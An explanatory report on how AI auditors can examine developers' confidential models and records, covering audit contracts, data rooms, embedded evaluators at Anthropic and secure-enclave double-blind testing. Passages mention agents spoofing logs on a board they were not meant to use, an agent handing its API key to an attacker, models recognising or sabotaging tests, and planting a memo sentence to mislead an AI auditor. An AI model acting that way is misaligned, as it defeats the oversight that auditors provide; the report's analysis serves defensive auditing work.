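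*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends direct government involvement in AI evaluations that need gray-box or white-box access, partly because the information is sensitive. The paper compared audits in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. Government auditors can hold security clearances and don't depend on repeat business from the developer. But nine cases and rough measures can show only a pattern, and the paper did not test whether public auditors leaked less.

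### What Pymetrics agreed to let its auditors publish

Northeastern had to send Pymetrics any publication thirty days in advance. The company could ask the university to remove proprietary information, and could delay publication by up to thirty more days to file a patent application. It could not edit the text or limit its distribution in any other way, and if it missed the deadline, the university could publish. If the findings were negative, Pymetrics could start fixing the problems and have the publication describe the fixes. The agreement's main weakness was that Pymetrics itself identified what was proprietary, but its rights were still much narrower than OpenAI's right to redact anything non-public from the 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident.

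*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The audit mainly tested whether the software enforced the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which the selection rate for any sex or racial group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The auditors found that it did. They also tried to use manipulated data to trick it into approving a biased model, but failed.

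The auditors also published findings that a cautious company might have preferred to keep private. Pymetrics' software allowed a data scientist to release a model without running the bias check. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. The amount of missing data also differed between demographic groups, although further tests suggested that this had no significant effect on compliance with the rule. Wilson says the published version of the team's final report leaves out only one section, on how Pymetrics trained its models.

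The case is good evidence that a company can protect its code and still allow a detailed public report. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites it as an example of good accountability. But Pymetrics passed, so the case doesn't show how the contract would have worked after a damning result. The company had also limited the audit's scope in advance. The auditors agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness or to look at combinations of race and sex, such as black women, and they did not examine whether the games predicted performance at work. Four Pymetrics employees are among the audit paper's authors, though it states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. According to Brookings, the audit disclosed no specific bias statistics for the finished models.

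### How HireVue restricted its readers

The Pymetrics contract also barred the company from editing the auditors' final report or circulating only part of it. HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments to employers, shows why such a term is useful.

In 2020 HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to examine its ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. HireVue (2021), a press release announcing the results, quoted the conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, anyone who wanted to read the eight-page report first had to sign a legal agreement. Brookings calls it a nondisclosure agreement.

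ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) contained qualifications that the quoted sentence did not convey. The auditors wrote that theirs "was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". They had looked at one use of one product line, and had accepted the company's word on whether it had made the promised improvements. VentureBeat noted that the report contained no analysis of training data or code.

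Little in those eight pages looks like a trade secret. The most specific finding was about the roughly 5% of video answers that the software set aside for a human to score. The share set aside differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue closed the gap by letting the algorithm score short answers too. A competitor would gain little from knowing this, but an employer or a job applicant might want to know it.

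HireVue rejected the criticism. Its chief executive told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the audit, and HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent by making the report public (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms*, 2021). According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), the full report could be downloaded by April 2022, and HireVue's chief data scientist said that the company never limited the information ORCAA could see.

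If that is right, the public was uninformed because readers who had not signed saw the favourable sentence without its context, not because of the auditors' access. An agreement that barred readers from repeating the report's contents would have stopped those who had signed from supplying that context. An auditor can guard against this with a clause that lets it publish its own summary, or correct the client in public, whenever the client quotes the report selectively.

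### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

A non-disparagement clause restricts an auditor's criticism of a developer, even when that criticism is based entirely on public facts. An auditor who told a journalist that the developer's published safety policy was weak would breach the clause without revealing any secret. The confidentiality clause already protects the developer's secrets by restricting what information the auditor can disclose, so a non-disparagement clause adds nothing to that protection.

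OpenAI's former exit terms contained both kinds of restriction. In a May 2024 report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, wrote that it forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Employees who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose equity they had already earned, which in many cases was probably worth millions of dollars.

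OpenAI backed down within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

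Whistleblowers then complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the agency, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. In August, US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he feared the agreements were stifling legally protected reports to the government. The following April, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that it included a sworn attack on Altman's integrity by one of them, who by then worked at Anthropic. Such criticism would have been very expensive for a former employee under the old terms.

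A non-disparagement clause could be as effective against an auditor as against someone with equity to lose, because an auditor usually wants to be invited back. A developer that worries about unfair criticism can ask instead for a chance to correct factual errors before publication and to print a reply. The auditor should insist on being able to disclose the restrictions it has accepted, so that readers can look up exactly what it agreed to keep confidential, as they can for Northeastern's audit of Pymetrics. OpenAI's former employees were not allowed to say that they had signed an agreement.

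## Data rooms, clean teams and on-site work

A developer can reduce the risk of a leak by controlling where auditors read sensitive material and what they can take away. Companies developed most of these methods long before modern AI, in mergers and lawsuits where they had to show secrets to competitors.

### Data rooms and clean teams in mergers

A company that is up for sale has to show its contracts, accounts and technology to bidders who may not buy it. It puts the documents in a data room, which used to be a guarded office and is now usually a website. The seller releases material in stages, so early bidders might see only summaries, while the final bidder might see prices and technical designs. Bidders can often view the most sensitive files but not download or print them. A watermark on each page names the reader, and the software logs who opened which file and when. Bidders submit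 questions on a numbered list, which leaves a record of what they asked and what the seller answered.

View-only files prevent bulk copying. A watermark can't stop anyone from photographing a screen, but it may show whose screen it was, and the logs help trace a leak afterwards. The seller still has to trust readers not to use what they remember. In an audit, a developer could also use the logs to see which files the auditors kept returning to and guess what they suspected.

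If the bidder is a competitor, sharing current prices may break competition law, because the two companies could stop competing before the deal closes. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Insilco, a manufacturer that had obtained customer-by-customer prices from a competitor it was about to buy. Companies now reduce this risk with a clean team, a small group that may read the sensitive files but has no role in pricing, sales or product planning. Many members are outside consultants, and lawyers check what the team passes on. The bidder's managers might learn that the merger would save $40 million a year without learning what the seller pays each supplier. This works only if the members keep the information confidential and the bidder doesn't move them into sales jobs soon afterwards.

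### Source-code review rooms

In a patent lawsuit, a company may have to let its opponent's lawyers and experts search its source code. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has an interim model protective order that applies in patent cases unless the judge adopts another one. The owner provides the code in searchable form in a secured room, on a secured computer with no internet or network connection. Reviewers may not copy any of it onto a device, and the owner may watch them only to make sure they don't record or copy the code. Reviewers can ask for paper copies of limited portions they need for court papers, expert reports or testimony. They must lock those copies away and keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code. Anyone who has seen the code also may not help obtain patents in the same field until two years after the case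 ends.

These rules make it very hard to take away a copy of a whole program, but an expert can still remember a clever design, so the order restricts later patent work.

A review room can also put the reviewer's work at risk. In a copyright lawsuit over training data, OpenAI let lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News search its datasets on machines it controlled. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers had to redo a good deal of work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change the lawyers had requested. An auditor in this position should insist on a backup the developer can't alter, perhaps an encrypted copy held by a third party.

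### How the methods carry over to AI audits

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, had something close to a merger data room when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that SecureBio received the unredacted report, 110 pages of supplementary material and, over two months, answers to more than 70 follow-up questions. That is enough to test a written argument closely, but SecureBio had only what Anthropic sent it.

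Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three levels of access. At the lowest, the company decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow inquiry. The middle level provides more information. The highest, which only METR has reached so far, provides access similar to an employee's.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could show its most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, in effect a clean team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. But auditors outside the clean team would have to sign conclusions that rest on evidence they haven't seen. Splitting the material further, so that nobody sees all of it, could hide a flaw altogether. If one auditor reads the training records and another reads the incident reports, neither may notice that the incidents began after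 a change in training.

### The METR team at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to its internal tools. 春夏冬 reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

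Because the evaluators use company hardware, Anthropic can log what they open and block copying, and confidential files needn't enter METR's systems. The six evaluators work under an enforceable contract, and METR has to keep them apart from the rest of its staff, even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, material covered by lawyer–client privilege and details of its models' architecture. It argues that evaluators, who also work with other companies, might leak something by accident, and that architecture is especially risky to leak but usually has little bearing on a risk assessment. If a question does depend on architecture, staff can share the details with explicit internal approval.

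That is a sensible default, but architecture sometimes matters a great deal. For example, a model designed to do more of its reasoning in internal activity and less in readable text would be harder to monitor. The evaluators would need to know enough about the design to realise they should ask about it. The exception for legal privilege could also become too broad if managers copied lawyers into awkward discussions.

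METR had spent weeks inside Anthropic before the company announced these terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Its investigation at OpenAI, by comparison, lasted six days.

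### Apollo Research's case for embedded evaluators

Like Brundage and colleagues, Apollo Research warns that tests of a finished model miss dangers from internal use and that a model may not behave normally in a test. It adds that a model used internally might sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs and how staff respond to warnings.

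The risks from internal use and poor procedures are a reason to put evaluators inside the company, because outsiders can't observe either by querying a finished model. A model's ability to recognise a test is mainly a reason to give auditors access to its internal activity, which they may be able to get remotely.

Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders could. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, takes different skills from building models and gives a developer no competitive advantage. A specialist evaluator could therefore develop those skills once and use them at several companies. It could also study sensitive details and publish only its conclusion. However, developers worry most about evaluators who work for several companies, as Anthropic's rule on architecture shows.

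### Finding out what is missing

The developer decides what goes into the data room, and an auditor may not know what it has left out. Corporate buyers have the same problem. Hewlett-Packard paid about $11 billion for the software company Autonomy in 2011, after examining it with professional advisers, and wrote down $8.8 billion the next year. In 2022 an English judge largely upheld Hewlett-Packard's civil fraud claims against two former Autonomy executives, although an American jury later acquitted one of them, the former chief executive, of criminal charges. A buyer can make the seller promise in the contract that its disclosures are accurate, and sue if they aren't, while an AI auditor that was misled would lose mainly its reputation.

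An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing its own sample. If 5% of the reports in a large incident archive contradict what the company has told the public, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 1% are contradictory, the chance falls to about 45%, and the auditor would need to read around 300 reports to get back to 95%. The calculation assumes a complete archive. No sample can include a report that someone deleted or never wrote, so the auditor should also look for gaps in the numbering and compare the archive with other records.

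Interviews can reveal that a document exists. An auditor might ask several engineers separately which incidents worried them most, then check whether those incidents appear in the files. The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they may hear over lunch about a problem that they would not have thought to ask about.

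Records that a company keeps for other purposes are useful because nobody wrote them with the auditor in mind. For example, if a developer's disclosed training runs account for only 70% of the computing time it paid for, the auditor can ask what used the rest.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and private versions of the August report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR could identify this difference in emphasis only because Anthropic had given it both versions.

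Outside data are harder for a developer to control. Using Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An auditor can investigate a mismatch like this, but it does not prove that anyone hid something.

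Logs can be wrong too. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed. The incident involved about 1,200 AI agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they were not supposed to have. An auditor therefore has to consider whether the models, as well as the company, could have falsified the evidence. Logs from systems that the agents cannot edit are more reliable.

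### When a company refuses access

ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, covers how financial auditors report that a client withheld evidence. If the missing evidence could hide a material error in a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the possible errors are both material and pervasive, the auditor declines to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer. The auditor can give an adverse opinion only with enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously wrong.

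When management imposes the restriction, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction, inform the board if it refuses, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If the auditor still can't get enough evidence and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where practicable and legal, or otherwise disclaim an opinion. The American standard for listed companies, PCAOB AS 3105, says that auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. Another international standard, ISA 580, requires management to confirm in writing that it has provided all relevant information.

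AI auditors could adopt most of this approach. An auditor that couldn't see one month's incident reports might qualify its conclusion and name the gap. If it had no access to records of how the company used its models internally, it should decline to say whether that use was safe. A named executive could also sign a statement that the company had withheld nothing relevant, which would make it less convincing for the company to claim later that it had overlooked some files.

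A refusal would harm an AI developer less, though. A company listed in the US can't meet its filing obligations with accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, whereas a developer in a voluntary audit can usually release its model anyway. METR has the right to state publicly what access it received at Anthropic, but in an earlier pilot with several companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it offered participants a "silent exit option". In financial auditing, by contrast, a missing opinion is itself a warning to investors.

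### Letting a regulator decide

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators, rather than companies, the final decision about access to data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want non-public data to study the risks these services pose to society apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the company.

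The platform has fifteen days to object that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". If it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data or offer different data that would serve the same purpose, and the regulator then decides. According to the law's recitals, commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025, a regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where they analyse data without taking it away. Platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what they can ask for.

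An AI audit could use the same procedure, with a neutral body ruling on trade-secret objections and the developer publishing a list of the types of records it keeps. The list would not reveal every missing document, but an auditor could see if a whole category was missing. Article 40 works because it is legally enforceable. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing the access to public data that another paragraph of the article gives researchers. In a voluntary audit, however, the developer could withdraw.

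### Independence after moving in

Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. But evaluators who work on a company's premises depend on it for equipment, access and the cooperation of its staff.

In September 2026, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

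METR has also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement in the pilot. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The reluctance to contest redactions is more worrying, because any careful auditor might drop a weak claim, but readers can't assess redacted material. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

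Payment creates a more familiar conflict. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture has reason to keep the relationship friendly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

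Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. Even so, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators after a year or two would help prevent this, but it would also remove people who have learned where to look.

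Another remedy is to have a colleague who has never met the client review the evaluators' work, but confidentiality makes this harder because METR's other staff can't see the evidence. A second auditor with its own access could check their work instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations.

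### The auditor as a source of leaks

An auditor that serves several developers collects secrets from all of them. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within a single internal project. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may know which company built it, and they call it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Only those researchers can see the model's answers, and each evaluation has its own private copy of METR's software.

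Much of METR's policy concerns ordinary carelessness, such as letting calendar entries show up on a meeting-room display, talking in rooms with poor soundproofing or betting on prediction markets. Even telling someone that METR does not have access to a model can reveal confidential information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

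The two security incidents of 2026 show the strengths and weaknesses of such a system. METR (2026) traces the first, in March, to a researcher with no access to sensitive material who was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the AI-written software silently turned off the login check, and an attacker got an agent's API key by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use models heavily, and because the credits were free and had no spending limit. Separating the projects worked, since the stolen key gave access only to public models.

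In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to the most advanced models, probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive data was there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same entry point, and METR had taken it offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read any private data.

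METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto separate infrastructure. Better security might not have prevented the May exposure, because confidentiality levels protect data only if people store it in the right place. Having embedded evaluators work on Anthropic's own machines reduces that risk, because results that never leave the company can't end up in the wrong METR database. A remote auditor needs another way to avoid holding a developer's secrets, such as running its tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor.

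## Running tests without revealing the model or the tests

A secure enclave can hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the developer. Auditors need that protection because a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it, by accident or on purpose. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. A data room doesn't prevent such leaks because it protects only the developer.

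### Secrets on both sides

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a privacy problem that arises when an evaluator needs something the model's owner wants to hide. They call it a mutual privacy problem if the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

Auditors need access to the weights, architecture and training data that developers keep secret. They also have test questions of their own to protect, which a developer has no real need to read. But the developer does want to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits and handling material securely, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the auditor work, which reveals the questions.

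Auditors may want to hide their methods and metrics too. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. They think Volkswagen could not have done this without knowing the test in such detail. An AI developer would need less ingenuity to cheat, because it usually knows when a test is happening and keeps control of the system throughout. Some test questions, such as those about cyberattacks, could also be dangerous if leaked.

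Most auditors send their questions through the developer's API, where the developer can read them. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data, but an auditor can't easily check that they comply. For this reason, the creators of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Secret tests face two reasonable objections. Outsiders can't judge whether the questions were any good, although an accreditation body could check them in confidence. Secrecy also limits how much developers can help auditors. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving the auditor more information about the model would bring many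 of the same benefits while preserving the auditor's independence.

A neutral intermediary could hold both sides' secrets and run the test, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary. An enclave is meant to replace it with a computer.

### How a test in an enclave works

Suppose a developer has a model and an auditor has 200 secret questions. Under the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the test would go roughly as follows.

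1. The two sides agree on the code that will run and on what will come out. They can try out their code on a dummy model and dummy questions.
2. One side rents a server with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the server sees only scrambled data.
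3. The chip reports which software it has loaded, a step called attestation. It computes a hash of each layer of software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It then signs the fingerprints with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it approved. Each also supplies a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
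5. If everything matches, each side encrypts its material and sends it in. The report contains a public key created inside that particular enclave, so no other machine can decrypt what they send.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed output to the agreed people and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether it was safe. A program that sent the weights to the auditor would still pass. Each side therefore has to review the other's code, which may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. Hidden code could then multiply matrices but couldn't open a network connection.

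Outsiders must also be able to rebuild the software from its public source and get the same fingerprints. Otherwise an auditor knows that the software hasn't changed but not what it does.

### The trials with GPT-2 and Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried out a method for running tests without revealing the model or the tests. It worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the computation took only 1 minute and 11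 seconds of that.

The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation, but it did not protect anything that needed protection. The researcher running the test could also see the model's whole architecture, which Anthropic now withholds by default, even from the METR team in its offices.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind repeated the exercise with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model by AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used reserve questions from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first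 double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers.

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges weaknesses in the setup. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering, so the auditors couldn't have all the code inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also can't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, on servers in Google's cloud.

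An auditor therefore has to trust Google, to some extent, not to read the questions. The arrangement is still a clear improvement on an API, because questions can't end up in a training set unless someone at Google deliberately tampers with the system.

Hiding the questions also makes the audit less useful to the developer. The developer can learn from a poor score that something is wrong, but its engineers will usually need examples to fix it. Any question the auditor reveals for this purpose can no longer be used as a secret test.

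### Pour Demain's design for deeper access

Both trials collected a model's answers to questions. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants auditors to study a model's internal activity as well. Its design, set out in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, adds an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" and a controlled exit to an enclave. The interface would let the auditor take measurements without seeing the weights, and the exit would limit what left the enclave. The auditor could record internal activity, alter it to see how the model's behaviour changed, or trace which parts of the network handled a question.

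Controlling what data leaves is essential because an auditor can use raw records of a model's internal activity to work out its weights. Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. If the list has 5,000 numbers, an auditor who records what goes into and comes out of that step for 5,000 sufficiently different inputs can recover the entire table by solving simultaneous equations, but could not do so from a few averages.

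In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a test of the design on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform. Running the model in an enclave slowed it by about 7% in ordinary use and about 33% with the measuring tools attached. The tools force the server's main processor to send instructions to the graphics chips one at a time, whereas it can normally trigger a long recorded sequence with one instruction. Because the enclave encrypts traffic between the processor and the chips, sending the instructions separately causes many more delays.

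In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that confidential testing would have to become significantly more efficient before it was viable for frontier models. An audit could tolerate a slowdown of a third, so speed no longer looks like the main obstacle for a model that fits on one server, but the largest models run across many. The measuring interface also still needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

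### AI auditors that read secret records

An enclave could also hold documents. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting a language model in an enclave with an organisation's private data. Outsiders would send it true-or-false questions and receive signed answers without seeing the data. The model could answer questions that an ordinary program can't, such as whether a manager overruled the safety team. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google, argues more generally that a capable model could act as a trusted third party where cryptography is impractical.

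Attestation would show that the agreed model had processed the files, but not that it had interpreted them correctly. The developer would still choose which files went in, as it does with a data room. If the AI auditor is an open-weight model, which both sides can inspect, the developer can also practise on its own copy until it finds wording that misleads the model. For example, a sentence buried in a memo might instruct the model to answer "false". Picking one of several models at random just before the audit would make this harder.

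AI auditors may also raise false alarms. An engineer's message about "killing the March run" may mean only that the team cancelled it. The developer would need a way to appeal, perhaps by submitting further records to the same enclave. AI auditors seem best suited to narrow questions that must be asked every week, such as whether the company has trained on users' private conversations. A human auditor with wider access would first have to work out what to ask, and return occasionally to check that all relevant records were still reaching the enclave.

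### How much an output reveals

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If the auditor receives a separate pass or fail for each of 200 questions, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible results, so the output reveals at most 200 bits. If it receives only the total score, there are 201 possible results, from 0 to 200, and the output reveals at most

log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7 bits.

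Both figures are tiny compared with the size of a model. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of GLM-5.1 take up about 6 trillion bits, so an auditor smuggling them out at 200 bits per test would need about 30 billion tests.

However, the number of bits does not measure their value. A single bit could reveal that an unreleased model has a capability rivals thought was years away, and Hattingh argues that an achieved capability can be a trade secret. It could also confirm that a developer had used a particular training method. The two sides therefore have to agree on what the output means as well as how long it is.

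Small outputs can also reveal a lot when combined. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities, so an auditor who could keep asking whether a training run used more than a given amount of computing power would soon know the amount quite precisely. Total scores can reveal individual results. If the auditor runs all 200 questions and then reruns them without question 17, the difference between the totals shows whether the model passed question 17, as long as its other results stay the same. The limit should therefore cover all the tests together. The system must also keep its count when an enclave shuts down, or anyone could reset the limit by restarting the enclave.

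### Weaknesses in the hardware

Limits on the output don't protect secrets if information escapes in some other way. Attackers have sometimes learned what a protected chip was doing from side effects such as timing, or by inducing faults in it. When a model runs across many graphics chips, the timing of the messages between them might also reveal something about the model's design. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concluded in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

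The worst failure would be the theft of a chip's signing secrets. The thief could make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine enclave, and the other side would check the signature, find nothing wrong and send its secrets to the thief. Attestation covers the firmware, so each side can refuse versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect against unreported ones.

The server's location also matters because some attacks require physical access. A developer will feel safest with the machine in its own building, but the auditor's test questions are most exposed there. A data centre that neither side controls is a sensible compromise.

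Cryptographic proofs can reduce this reliance on hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, which ties it to a fixed set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced that answer, and anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. If the public service supplied proofs for the same commitment, customers could tell that they were using the model the auditor had tested. But producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and the proof-based audits that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole test. A proof also doesn't show whether an answer is true or safe.

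### When more queries can replace deeper access

An auditor that needs less access exposes fewer secrets, whatever the safeguards. Goyal and colleagues used simulated audits to measure how much an auditor's performance suffers when it has less access. They trained the auditing networks on examples with known answers and ran each combination of access, queries and network size 64 times.

| Audit task | Systems audited | Queries or transcripts | Parameters in the auditing network |
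|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect a swapped response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models with 24–72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 per model | about 1,200–30,000 |

The fairness gap was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditing networks with at least 10,000 parameters. A larger auditing network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

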